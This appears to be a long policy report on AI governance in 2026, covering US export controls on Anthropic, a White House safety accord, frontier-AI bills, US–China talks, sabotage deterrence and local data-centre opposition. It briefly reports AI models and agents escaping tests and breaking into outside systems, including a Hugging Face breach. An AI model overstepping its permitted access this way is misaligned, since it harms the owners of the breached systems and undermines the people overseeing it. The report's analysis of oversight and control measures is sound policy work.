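Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic says it will give designated agencies expanded early access to a future model and its safeguards when that model materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing. It trained a new filter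 that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute requires government approval for an AI model, but Anthropic had in effect needed it for eighteen days. The Tunisian site Noqta (2026) reports that Lutnick also reserved the right, in his letter, to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. If that is right, the emergency measure led to an informal licence with no published conditions.

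OpenAI limited its next release without a government order. On June 26, it announced that the government had seen its new models in advance and had asked it to release them only to a small group of partners at first. It had also told the government which partners were taking part. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, identifies the model as GPT-5.6. OpenAI called the delay a short-term step towards wider availability in the following weeks. Two weeks earlier, the government had taken a competitor's best product off the market in an evening, so OpenAI's managers would have known what could happen if they refused. The company may also have had its own reasons to be careful with a powerful model.

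### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration's next major step was a voluntary agreement, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process. The controls must also keep models from hacking into other systems, as several signatories' models had recently done.

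Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Officials and the companies added deadlines at a meeting on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The promise about boards is weaker, because the companies only "will aim to have" a committee meet by that January date.

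Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the Accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. A developer could therefore hire an auditor it expects to be lenient, and outsiders would have no agreed standard for judging the audit. But the public can check whether the companies meet the dates, and auditors who find a problem will create a record that a court or congressional committee might later obtain.

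The Accord may also give the government more influence than its text suggests. A company that misses a deadline faces no fine, but it may soon need the same officials' goodwill to release a model. According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### What new laws would allow

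Three bills, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, would give federal officials explicit power over frontier models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), they share a basic design: a new regulator in the Commerce Department sets up evaluations, and the government can block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Other proposals would go further. The states have so far mostly required information.

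| Measure | What it would let a government do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Oversee private verifiers and stop dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | July version in a House committee; revised by Rep. Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Withhold the approval that an advanced model would need before release | New proposal from Sen. Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Place evaluators inside companies, set safety standards, block releases and limit the pace of development | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
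| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown of a system | In a House committee |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Stop anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence | Introduced, not passed |
| California SB 53 | Demand published safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Demand safety plans and faster incident reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
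| Illinois SB 315 | Require annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

MONITOR is the closest to what the administration already does. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the current approach by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Unlike now, companies could read the criteria beforehand. Anthropic had asked for something similar on the night of the June order, saying it supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

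The bills differ on who should test the models. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators. Private verifiers might find it easier to hire skilled people, but a verifier that wants a developer's business next year has a reason to go easy on it. Government evaluators avoid that problem, but an administration that wanted to punish a developer could pressure its own evaluators.

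SAFE AI is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let CAISI make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. These powers would extend the state's control beyond the release of models to their training. The bill would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Its emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months to do so.

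The July version of the FRONTIER bill already allowed the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill came out of long negotiations between Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber abilities had motivated her to support the bill.

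Obernolte wanted one national standard. Trahan's office said the original bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Trahan proposed keeping any state law that protects people more than the federal one. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, so it may have lost its main Republican supporter because of the change.

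The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test with an unreleased model.

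Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently. Their September summary defined it partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", and separately as systems able to dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The power to dominate humans is a recognisable danger, but the comparison with human performance needs much more detail, because current models already beat most people at many mental tasks and a prosecutor would have to know how many are enough. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI systems that people use today.

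Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes licensing AI companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which is not yet a bill. AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to operate. This would give legislators a say in whether a company can operate at all, which is far more power than the right to delay a model.

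State laws give governments much less control than any of these proposals. SB 53 makes large developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Paypers, a payments-industry publication, reported in November that New York will allow 72 hours and fine a first violation up to $1 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state. These duties would not have kept Fable off the market. Their advantage is that they apply to every company above a published threshold, regardless of how officials feel about it.

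Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override him. He has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and in September he dismissed talk of AI destroying the world as a "hoax". A strict law before 2029 therefore probably requires either his agreement or an event that frightens many Republicans.

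### What forecasters expected

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028, which he called "The Project" and compared to the Manhattan Project. He thought no startup could be trusted to handle superintelligence. He suggested that the companies might end up with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not insist that the government formally own them.

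The researchers who proposed soft nationalization were responding to him. They argued that taking over companies worth more than a trillion dollars would meet enormous legal and political resistance, and could damage the competition that had put America ahead. Above all, they argued that the government would not need a takeover, because it could meet its national security goals by combining smaller measures. They expected it to add more of these measures as its worries grew.

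So far, their forecast has done better. The levers they listed included early government access to models, bans on access for categories of foreigners, and official approval of customers, and all three appeared in some form within a month in 2026. They also expected the line between regulation and nationalization to blur, which fits a commerce secretary "approving" a model without a licensing law. But they predicted that control would tighten progressively. Instead, the government used a severe measure in June, withdrew it after 18 days, and settled for voluntary promises in September.

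The dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not arrived, so he could still be right. One critic of the soft-nationalization forecast objected that it treated AI too much like a normal technology. If leaders became convinced that superintelligence was close and dangerous, the critic argued, they would overcome the legal and economic obstacles. The railway takeover supports this argument, since Congress gave Wilson the powers he needed in a war. The events of 2026 can't settle the matter, because the president was still calling the danger a hoax.

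### The worry that governments will lose control

Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the opposite concern. In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), he asks whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they decided to in future. He imagines an international agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of computation and moves large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. This is feasible now because a few factories make nearly all the best chips, and most of those chips are in relatively few places.

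Progress in training methods could undermine such a limit. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, then in three years, at the low estimate, a training run of the same length would take about 3,700 chips, which inspectors could probably still find. At the high estimate, it would take less than one. Because the range is so wide, a government could not safely plan on any one limit lasting many years. It would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research itself.

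Restraint becomes even harder once someone has trained a dangerous model. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but running the model takes only a few. The leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, so no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but the political influence of AI companies as reversible.

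His argument depends on a broad definition of danger, which includes any model that people could modify to help build a harmful successor. He assumes that no existing system fits this definition. That assumption is becoming harder to defend as developers hand more of their own research to their models, and if he is wrong, some of the opportunity to act has already passed. His full plan also needs rival states to inspect one another, so the US government could not carry it out alone.

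The June order fits both Barnett's worry and the soft-nationalization forecast. Lutnick could shut down Fable with one letter because the model ran on computers that an American company controlled. But Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Moonshot publishes Kimi models for anyone to download, and a US order could not recall those copies. The US government may therefore be losing control of the technology even as it gains power over a few American companies.

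Barnett wants governments to track chips and prepare monitoring now, while it is relatively cheap, even if they never use it to stop anyone. These systems would also make it easier for officials to repeat an order like June's, or to extend such an order from releases to training. His proposal would be safer if Congress first decided what evidence officials need before they restrict a developer, and how quickly a court must review the restriction.

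## How do other governments respond, and could states fight over AI developers?

The US government can give orders to American developers, but its decisions also affect customers and rivals abroad. China's government has already fought its own technology companies and won. American allies rely on models that the US government can cut off with a single letter. If AI became powerful enough, a rival state might try to sabotage a foreign developer instead of competing with it.

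### China's bargain with its technology companies

On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks operated like pawnshops and that regulators were holding back innovation. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to sell shares worth about $34 billion, which would have been the largest offering in history. The Shanghai exchange halted the sale ten days after the speech, two days before trading was due to start.

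The regulators had a serious argument. Ant arranged consumer loans on a huge scale but kept only about 2 per cent on its own books, so banks would bear most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. Draft rules published that week would have made online lenders fund at least 30 per cent of the loans they made jointly with banks. Still, officials had known about Ant's business for years, and the timing suggested that Ma's remarks influenced their decision.

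The campaign soon spread. Alibaba paid a fine of about $2.8 billion in April 2021 for abusing its market position. That July, officials removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in core subjects. The China analysts Wang and Gewirtz write that few of the country's technology companies escaped, that Alibaba lost around two-thirds of its market value, and that venture capital funding collapsed. A property slump and American chip restrictions also hurt Chinese technology in these years, so the crackdown probably caused only part of the decline.

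Beijing's control over AI is more routine. Since August 2023, it has required a security assessment before the launch of chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion. According to Wang and Gewirtz, officials also test whether models can anticipate the government's political sensitivities. Officials have stopped companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, to help domestic chipmakers, and have restricted foreign travel by certain AI researchers. They also ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, even though Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025.

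In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology that is already public, and that it covers installing a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of it through a website or app. The draft is therefore narrower on remote access than the US order of June. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

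The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Officials have little need to seize companies because they can influence them through licences, data rules, government purchases and access to computing power. Seizure could also drive away the engineers who make a laboratory valuable. The essay predicts that Beijing would take tougher measures if, for example, a laboratory became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if an American developer crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms.

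### Was Washington heading for its own Jack Ma moment?

In late June 2026, while Fable was still offline, Wang and Gewirtz argued that the United States was close to making the same mistake. An executive preparing to sell shares had criticised the government, and the government had retaliated more harshly than anyone expected. The United States had used export controls against Chinese companies for a decade and was now using them against an American one. Wang and Gewirtz thought such self-inflicted damage might threaten AI progress more than Chinese competition did.

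They blamed both sides. In their view, the heads of AI companies should stop "doom trolling", meaning making frightening claims about their products without a plan to work with the government on the dangers. They also thought officials should not let trust break down when the stakes are so high, and that both sides should update their understanding of Chinese AI.

The comparison is strongest for the government's methods. In both countries, officials acted suddenly and with wide discretion, and other companies noticed. OpenAI agreed to limit its next release without being ordered to, much as Chinese companies learned to guess what regulators wanted. The official reasons were plausible in both cases, so it was hard for outsiders to tell whether officials were regulating or taking revenge.

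Ant lost its offering, and Ma gave up control of the company in 2023. But Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic after eighteen days, and Anthropic went public in November in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever. Anthropic had also been able to sue over the Pentagon's designation, and won one of its two cases. Wang and Gewirtz had expected the United States to suffer less than China did, and noted that nobody in China doubts who will win a struggle between the state and a company.

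The US system may be less predictable for developers than China's. A Chinese developer knows before launch that it needs approval, and roughly what officials will look for, whereas Anthropic learned of the objection to Fable three days after releasing it. The Cairo Review warns that China may gradually stifle its developers with supervision, while the United States may leave them alone until a crisis and then improvise. A developer can plan for supervision more easily than for an improvised response, even if supervision leaves it less freedom.

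### Why allies want their own systems

The June order barred foreigners with no exception for allies, so it treated a British hospital the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that the order proved right every adviser who had been urging governments, from Ireland to Israel, to develop their own AI. "AI sovereignty" is the idea that a government should not depend on others for tools this important.

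A national model would only partly solve the problem, because most countries would still run it on computers rented from American companies, which answer to the US government. According to a Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project report cited by Prospect, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet control 85 per cent of Canada's cloud computing, and close to 70 per cent in most countries.

Governments had begun to spend money on this before June:

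- **European Union:** The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres in February 2025.
- **United Kingdom:** The government set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million.
- **India:** The cabinet approved an AI programme worth about $1.25 billion in March 2024, and officials later chose the startup Sarvam to build a national language model.
- **Gulf states:** The Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with OpenAI and other American partners.

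The June order strengthened the case for these programmes, but their public budgets are still small compared with what Anthropic alone has agreed to spend on computing. The Abu Dhabi project also shows that a country can host a data centre and still depend on the United States, because the chips need American export licences.

Downloading a Chinese model is much cheaper. Many of the best Chinese models are open, so a ministry can run them on its own hardware and no foreign government can switch them off. The Cairo Review predicts that the Fable episode will make these models more attractive because they offer predictable access, even if American ones are better. That would undermine one aim of the officials who imposed the controls, which was to keep the American lead.

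Chinese models carry political risks too. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new versions, and Washington could punish those who use existing ones. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the scholar Cai Cuihong said in an interview published by Fudan University that Washington might effectively ban Chinese models without announcing it, by putting their developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, or by restricting American firms from hosting the models.

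Allies have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. A country that supplies something the United States needs may get more security from a firm agreement on access to American models than from a second-rate national model. For most governments, the cheapest protection is probably to have an open model ready for essential services and keep buying the best American model for everything else.

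### Deterrence by sabotage

Allies worry about losing access to American AI, while rivals have to worry about what the United States might do with it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how foreign governments might react if American developers were about to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work. Some might fear that the United States would use it to threaten their survival as states, and might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent that. This is another commitment problem, because no court could hold the United States to a promise not to use AI this way.

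In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed a way to manage this fear. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, sets out its reasoning in roughly these steps:

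1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others.
2. The major powers know this, so they spy on one another's progress.
3. A state that sees a rival getting close will sabotage the rival's project.
4. Each state expects this, so none dares to make an open bid for dominance.

The sabotage would escalate, perhaps from secretly corrupting a training run to damaging the data centre itself. Under the proposal, governments would tell one another in advance what would provoke each response, build AI data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to know they are safe.

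Its main trigger is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, consider this the most likely way for one state to leap ahead and a likely way for people to lose control. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they see as the real aggression. They also think frontier projects are easy to sabotage, because their data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most developers is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

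### Can a rival see the danger in time?

Arnold doubts that intelligence agencies could tell when to act. They can count chips and photograph data centres, but hardware is a poor measure of progress if a better algorithm can replace much of it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and equipment than leading American ones, and senior US officials from two administrations said it had surprised them. Research is also scattered across many laboratories and may advance faster than spies can report.

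The agencies could therefore make either of two errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might not discover a real breakthrough until it was too late. Better spying would make both errors less likely, but the spies might also steal the research, which would make the other side more secretive.

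Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. They argue that states would spy and make mistakes anyway, and that inspections and agreed warnings would at least reduce the mistakes. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it does not show that the proposed inspections would work quickly enough.

The trigger is also hard to observe. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous research from research in which AI assists, but developers have been moving gradually from the second towards the first. If AI agents at one company designed, ran and assessed every experiment, and a person approved the list each morning, a rival could not tell from satellite pictures whether that person ever rejected an experiment.

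Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there may be no obvious threshold. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be. The analogy is imperfect because everyone would notice a national power cut, whereas a state might have to bomb a data centre based on a disputed intelligence report.

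### Would sabotage lead to war?

Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses its logic in a short formula. Let *π* be the chance that a surprise attack destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. A state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than

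(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

With invented values of 1 for *I* and 100 for *D*, an attack with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 12. If the chance is 10 per cent, the prize must be worth more than 910. States therefore hide missiles in submarines, which keeps the chance of a successful attack, *π*, low and makes waiting safe.

The paper argues that waiting would be unsafe in a race to AGI. If the leader could control its system, it would dominate so completely that the other side could not retaliate. If the system escaped control, both sides would face ruin. Each would therefore have a strong reason to move first. This argument depends on an advantage so complete that nuclear weapons no longer matter. Until someone has that advantage, a state that bombs an American or Chinese data centre must still expect retaliation from a nuclear power.

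Mazarr, who works at the research institute RAND, thinks this makes MAIM's heavier threats hard to believe. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could get away with striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would have to stay ready to strike first, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

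Cyberattacks would be less provocative than missile strikes, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that missiles would be the only option left if developers made their systems very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. The paper still describes deterrence as promising if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance were clearly imminent, though more likely to slow AI than to stop it permanently.

Threats may also fail to deter. Three RAND researchers, including Mazarr, argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it might as well keep racing. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But a government that learns its rival is hostile may escalate.

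Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and would protect its society against smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. His view of the near future has held up fairly well. He expected a series of serious but limited incidents, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems without giving any country dominance. But if AI took over AI research and progress became very fast, his plan would offer little protection to the country that fell behind.

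On the evidence so far, MAIM's proposals for advance warnings, inspections and agreed definitions are much easier to defend than its threats, and they would also help under Mazarr's plan. Neither government has publicly adopted MAIM, but their agencies don't need a new doctrine to spy on data centres or prepare to disrupt them.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, mostly alongside trade. They held their first dialogue during a round of trade negotiations in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and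 a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account was more general, with Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

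| Subject | What exists in writing | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | US fact sheet and Chinese state media, September | Who takes part and what they may decide |
| Channel for AI incidents | US fact sheet and Chinese state media, September | What counts as an incident and how soon to report it |
| Military crisis communication | Chinese statement that both sides will sign a memorandum | The terms, and whether AI is included |
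| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's prepared remarks of November 10, as an expectation | Which tests, and whether developers join in |
| Human involvement in military decisions | No statement from the talks | Which operations are "major" and how anyone would check |

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Even a monitored version would allow heavy reliance on machines, because a commander who approves a thousand machine-selected targets in an hour is, in a sense, involved in every decision.

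None of these commitments limits how powerful a model either country may train. During the September visit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

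The incident channel could still prevent a war. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's training run fails overnight and engineers suspect American hackers. If an American company's AI agent had escaped a test and caused the failure, a quick call could explain this before anyone retaliated. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says the dialogue is partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But the caller would need to know what had happened, and the Australian government did not learn of OpenAI's June 2026 breach of a Medicare portal until September. The channel will be slow if developers do not promptly report incidents to their own governments.

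### A developer with business in several countries

An American developer's European customers will want to know what happens if Washington orders another cut-off. Although the developer cannot promise to break US law, it can promise notice where the law allows, help with moving to another supplier, and a tested fallback, perhaps an open model that the customer already holds. It could also check users' nationality, so that an order against foreigners would not disconnect Americans as well. But those checks would make such an order less disruptive at home, and therefore easier for officials to issue.

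A developer that cooperates with its own government may lose trust elsewhere. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China, and that Chinese analysts take this as proof that American laboratories serve the state. A European ministry might reach a milder version of that conclusion. The developer can reduce the damage by separating its military work from its commercial service and letting foreign customers inspect how it does so, though no technical barrier will satisfy a customer who fears an order from Washington.

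An order like June's would also cover the developer's foreign employees, including engineers. The developer can prepare by arranging for essential systems to be run by people who would not need a licence, but it should not quietly turn this into a hiring policy against foreigners. If the developer buys a Chinese startup, Beijing may restrict the travel of the startup's researchers or, as with Manus, undo the purchase.

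The Abu Dhabi data centre is subject to at least two governments. The Emirati authorities control the land and electricity, while the US government controls the supply of new chips and restricts who may rent them. The developer therefore has to know who its tenants are, including who owns any local shell company that rents from it. Spreading its computing across several countries makes the developer less dependent on any one host government, but gives more governments a way to interrupt its work.

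Advice conflicts on how to build AI data centers that states might come to see as military targets. Under MAIM, they would be built at remote sites that rivals can watch and, if necessary, damage. Mazarr wants them hidden, dispersed and hardened. Developers also need strong security to stop thieves from copying their models, but a suspicious rival could mistake that for preparation to race. Developers cannot resolve this alone, because only governments can agree on which protections they will not treat as a threat.

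## What conflicts arise with voters, courts and a developer's own staff?

Voters, courts and employees can obstruct a frontier developer, as governments can. In the second half of 2026, towns refused permission to build data centres, judges ordered companies to change how they work, and researchers quit.

### Why voters turned on data centres

People who fear losing their jobs to AI have few officials to complain to, because companies decide when to release their models. But companies need land, water, a grid connection and local permits to build a data centre. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that this made data centres a convenient proxy for wider worries about AI. Candidates in both parties ran advertisements against data centres, and opponents held a nationwide protest on July 18.

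Data centres also cause grievances of their own. Neighbours live with the noise and share their water and power supply with the data centre, while most people who use its models live somewhere else. Even neighbours who choose not to use chatbots usually can't switch electricity companies. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that developers are more likely to build in communities of colour, a complaint long made about polluting industry. It traces much of the movement against data centres to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. Such groups want a say in whether a company may build at all, which cheaper electricity would not give them.

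On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Other trackers counted up to 46 measures in total.

The measures varied widely in severity. Most of the examples below come from Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026), and the Kansas example comes from The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

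| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Cap on electricity | Upper Sandusky, Ohio: no new data centre above 25 megawatts |
| Cap on water | Kansas: for ten years, none that uses more than 100,000 gallons a day |
| Cap on size | North Berwick, Maine: none of 25,000 square feet or more |
| Complete ban | Hubbard, Ohio: no new data centres at all |
| Temporary pause | Eliot, Freedom, Peru and Wiscasset, Maine: none of any size until the pause ends |
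| Public approval | Grove City, Ohio: voters must approve large developments |

A cap of 25 megawatts was the most common approach, particularly in the Midwest. It allows an ordinary data centre but rules out the kind that frontier developers want. The campus being built for OpenAI and Oracle in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is rated at 902 megawatts, about 36 times the cap. Critics say the cap has no clear technical basis and is hard to measure.

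The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people where Applied Digital is building a $3 billion data centre. Residents voted about 325 to 105 against extra review of large projects, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*. The measure would not have stopped the existing project. The mayor opposed it as vague and expensive for a small town, and said the vote was not a referendum on data centres. A councillor said in The Straits Times' *US midterms* that if the measure had passed, Applied Digital might have taken its site out of the town, which would then have lost the tax revenue.

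Harwood is therefore good evidence that voters care about tax revenue once a data centre is certain to go ahead, but only weak evidence that they like data centres. The case also shows why people complain about secrecy. The mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company, and construction began 21 days after the announcement. He defended the agreement by saying that the project would otherwise have gone to neighbouring Fargo, leaving Harwood close to the data centre but without the tax revenue.

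### What the industry offers in return

Defenders of data centres point to jobs, taxes and investment. The economists Guo and Seshadri (2026) examined these claims for Wisconsin in *Winning the AI Race* and found the jobs argument weakest. Microsoft employed more than 3,000 workers at the peak of its first construction phase in Mount Pleasant, but nearly 550 people, including contractors, work there now. A programme in Illinois attracted about $10.7 billion of investment with a commitment to only 731 new full-time jobs, or roughly $15 million of investment per job.

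The tax argument is better, at least for the host town, though the rest of the state helps to pay for the project. Microsoft could eventually bring Mount Pleasant more than $76 million a year in property tax, although much of that will first repay debt from preparing the site. Wisconsin also exempts data centre equipment from sales tax, and state forecasters expect the exemption to cost $369 million a year once four certified projects are running.

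The effect of data centres on household electricity bills depends largely on who pays for the new power stations and lines. If data centres pay the full cost, their extra purchases can spread the fixed costs of the grid and lower everyone else's bills. Guo and Seshadri estimate that if a Wisconsin utility instead shifted a quarter of the cost to other customers, a typical household would pay $8 to $10 more a month, assuming data centres account for 40 per cent of the utility's new spending. If they account for 25 per cent of that spending, the increase would be $5 to $6.

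Colman (2026), in *Data center industry confronts the affordability debate*, reported that the industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, began a public campaign in May against the belief that its members are the main cause of rising electricity bills. Guo and Seshadri largely agree with the industry about past increases, since most of Wisconsin's recent ones came before the building boom. But they warn that future demand could outrun supply and raise prices even if every data centre covered its own costs. In April, Wisconsin's regulator required the largest customers of one utility to pay for the generation built for them and to provide financial guarantees. An Oracle subsidiary sued after the regulator refused to relax the credit requirements. The lawsuit is unlikely to have helped persuade residents that the industry wants to cover its own costs.

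Some companies now pay towns directly. *How Data Centers Can Survive Future Elections* (Rosado, 2026) lists Google's payments of $400,000 a year for 15 years to Cedar Rapids, Iowa. The city has roughly 137,000 residents, so this comes to about three dollars per resident each year. CoreWeave's agreement with Lancaster, Pennsylvania, may be worth more to residents because it is legally binding for 20 years and caps the water the company can take.

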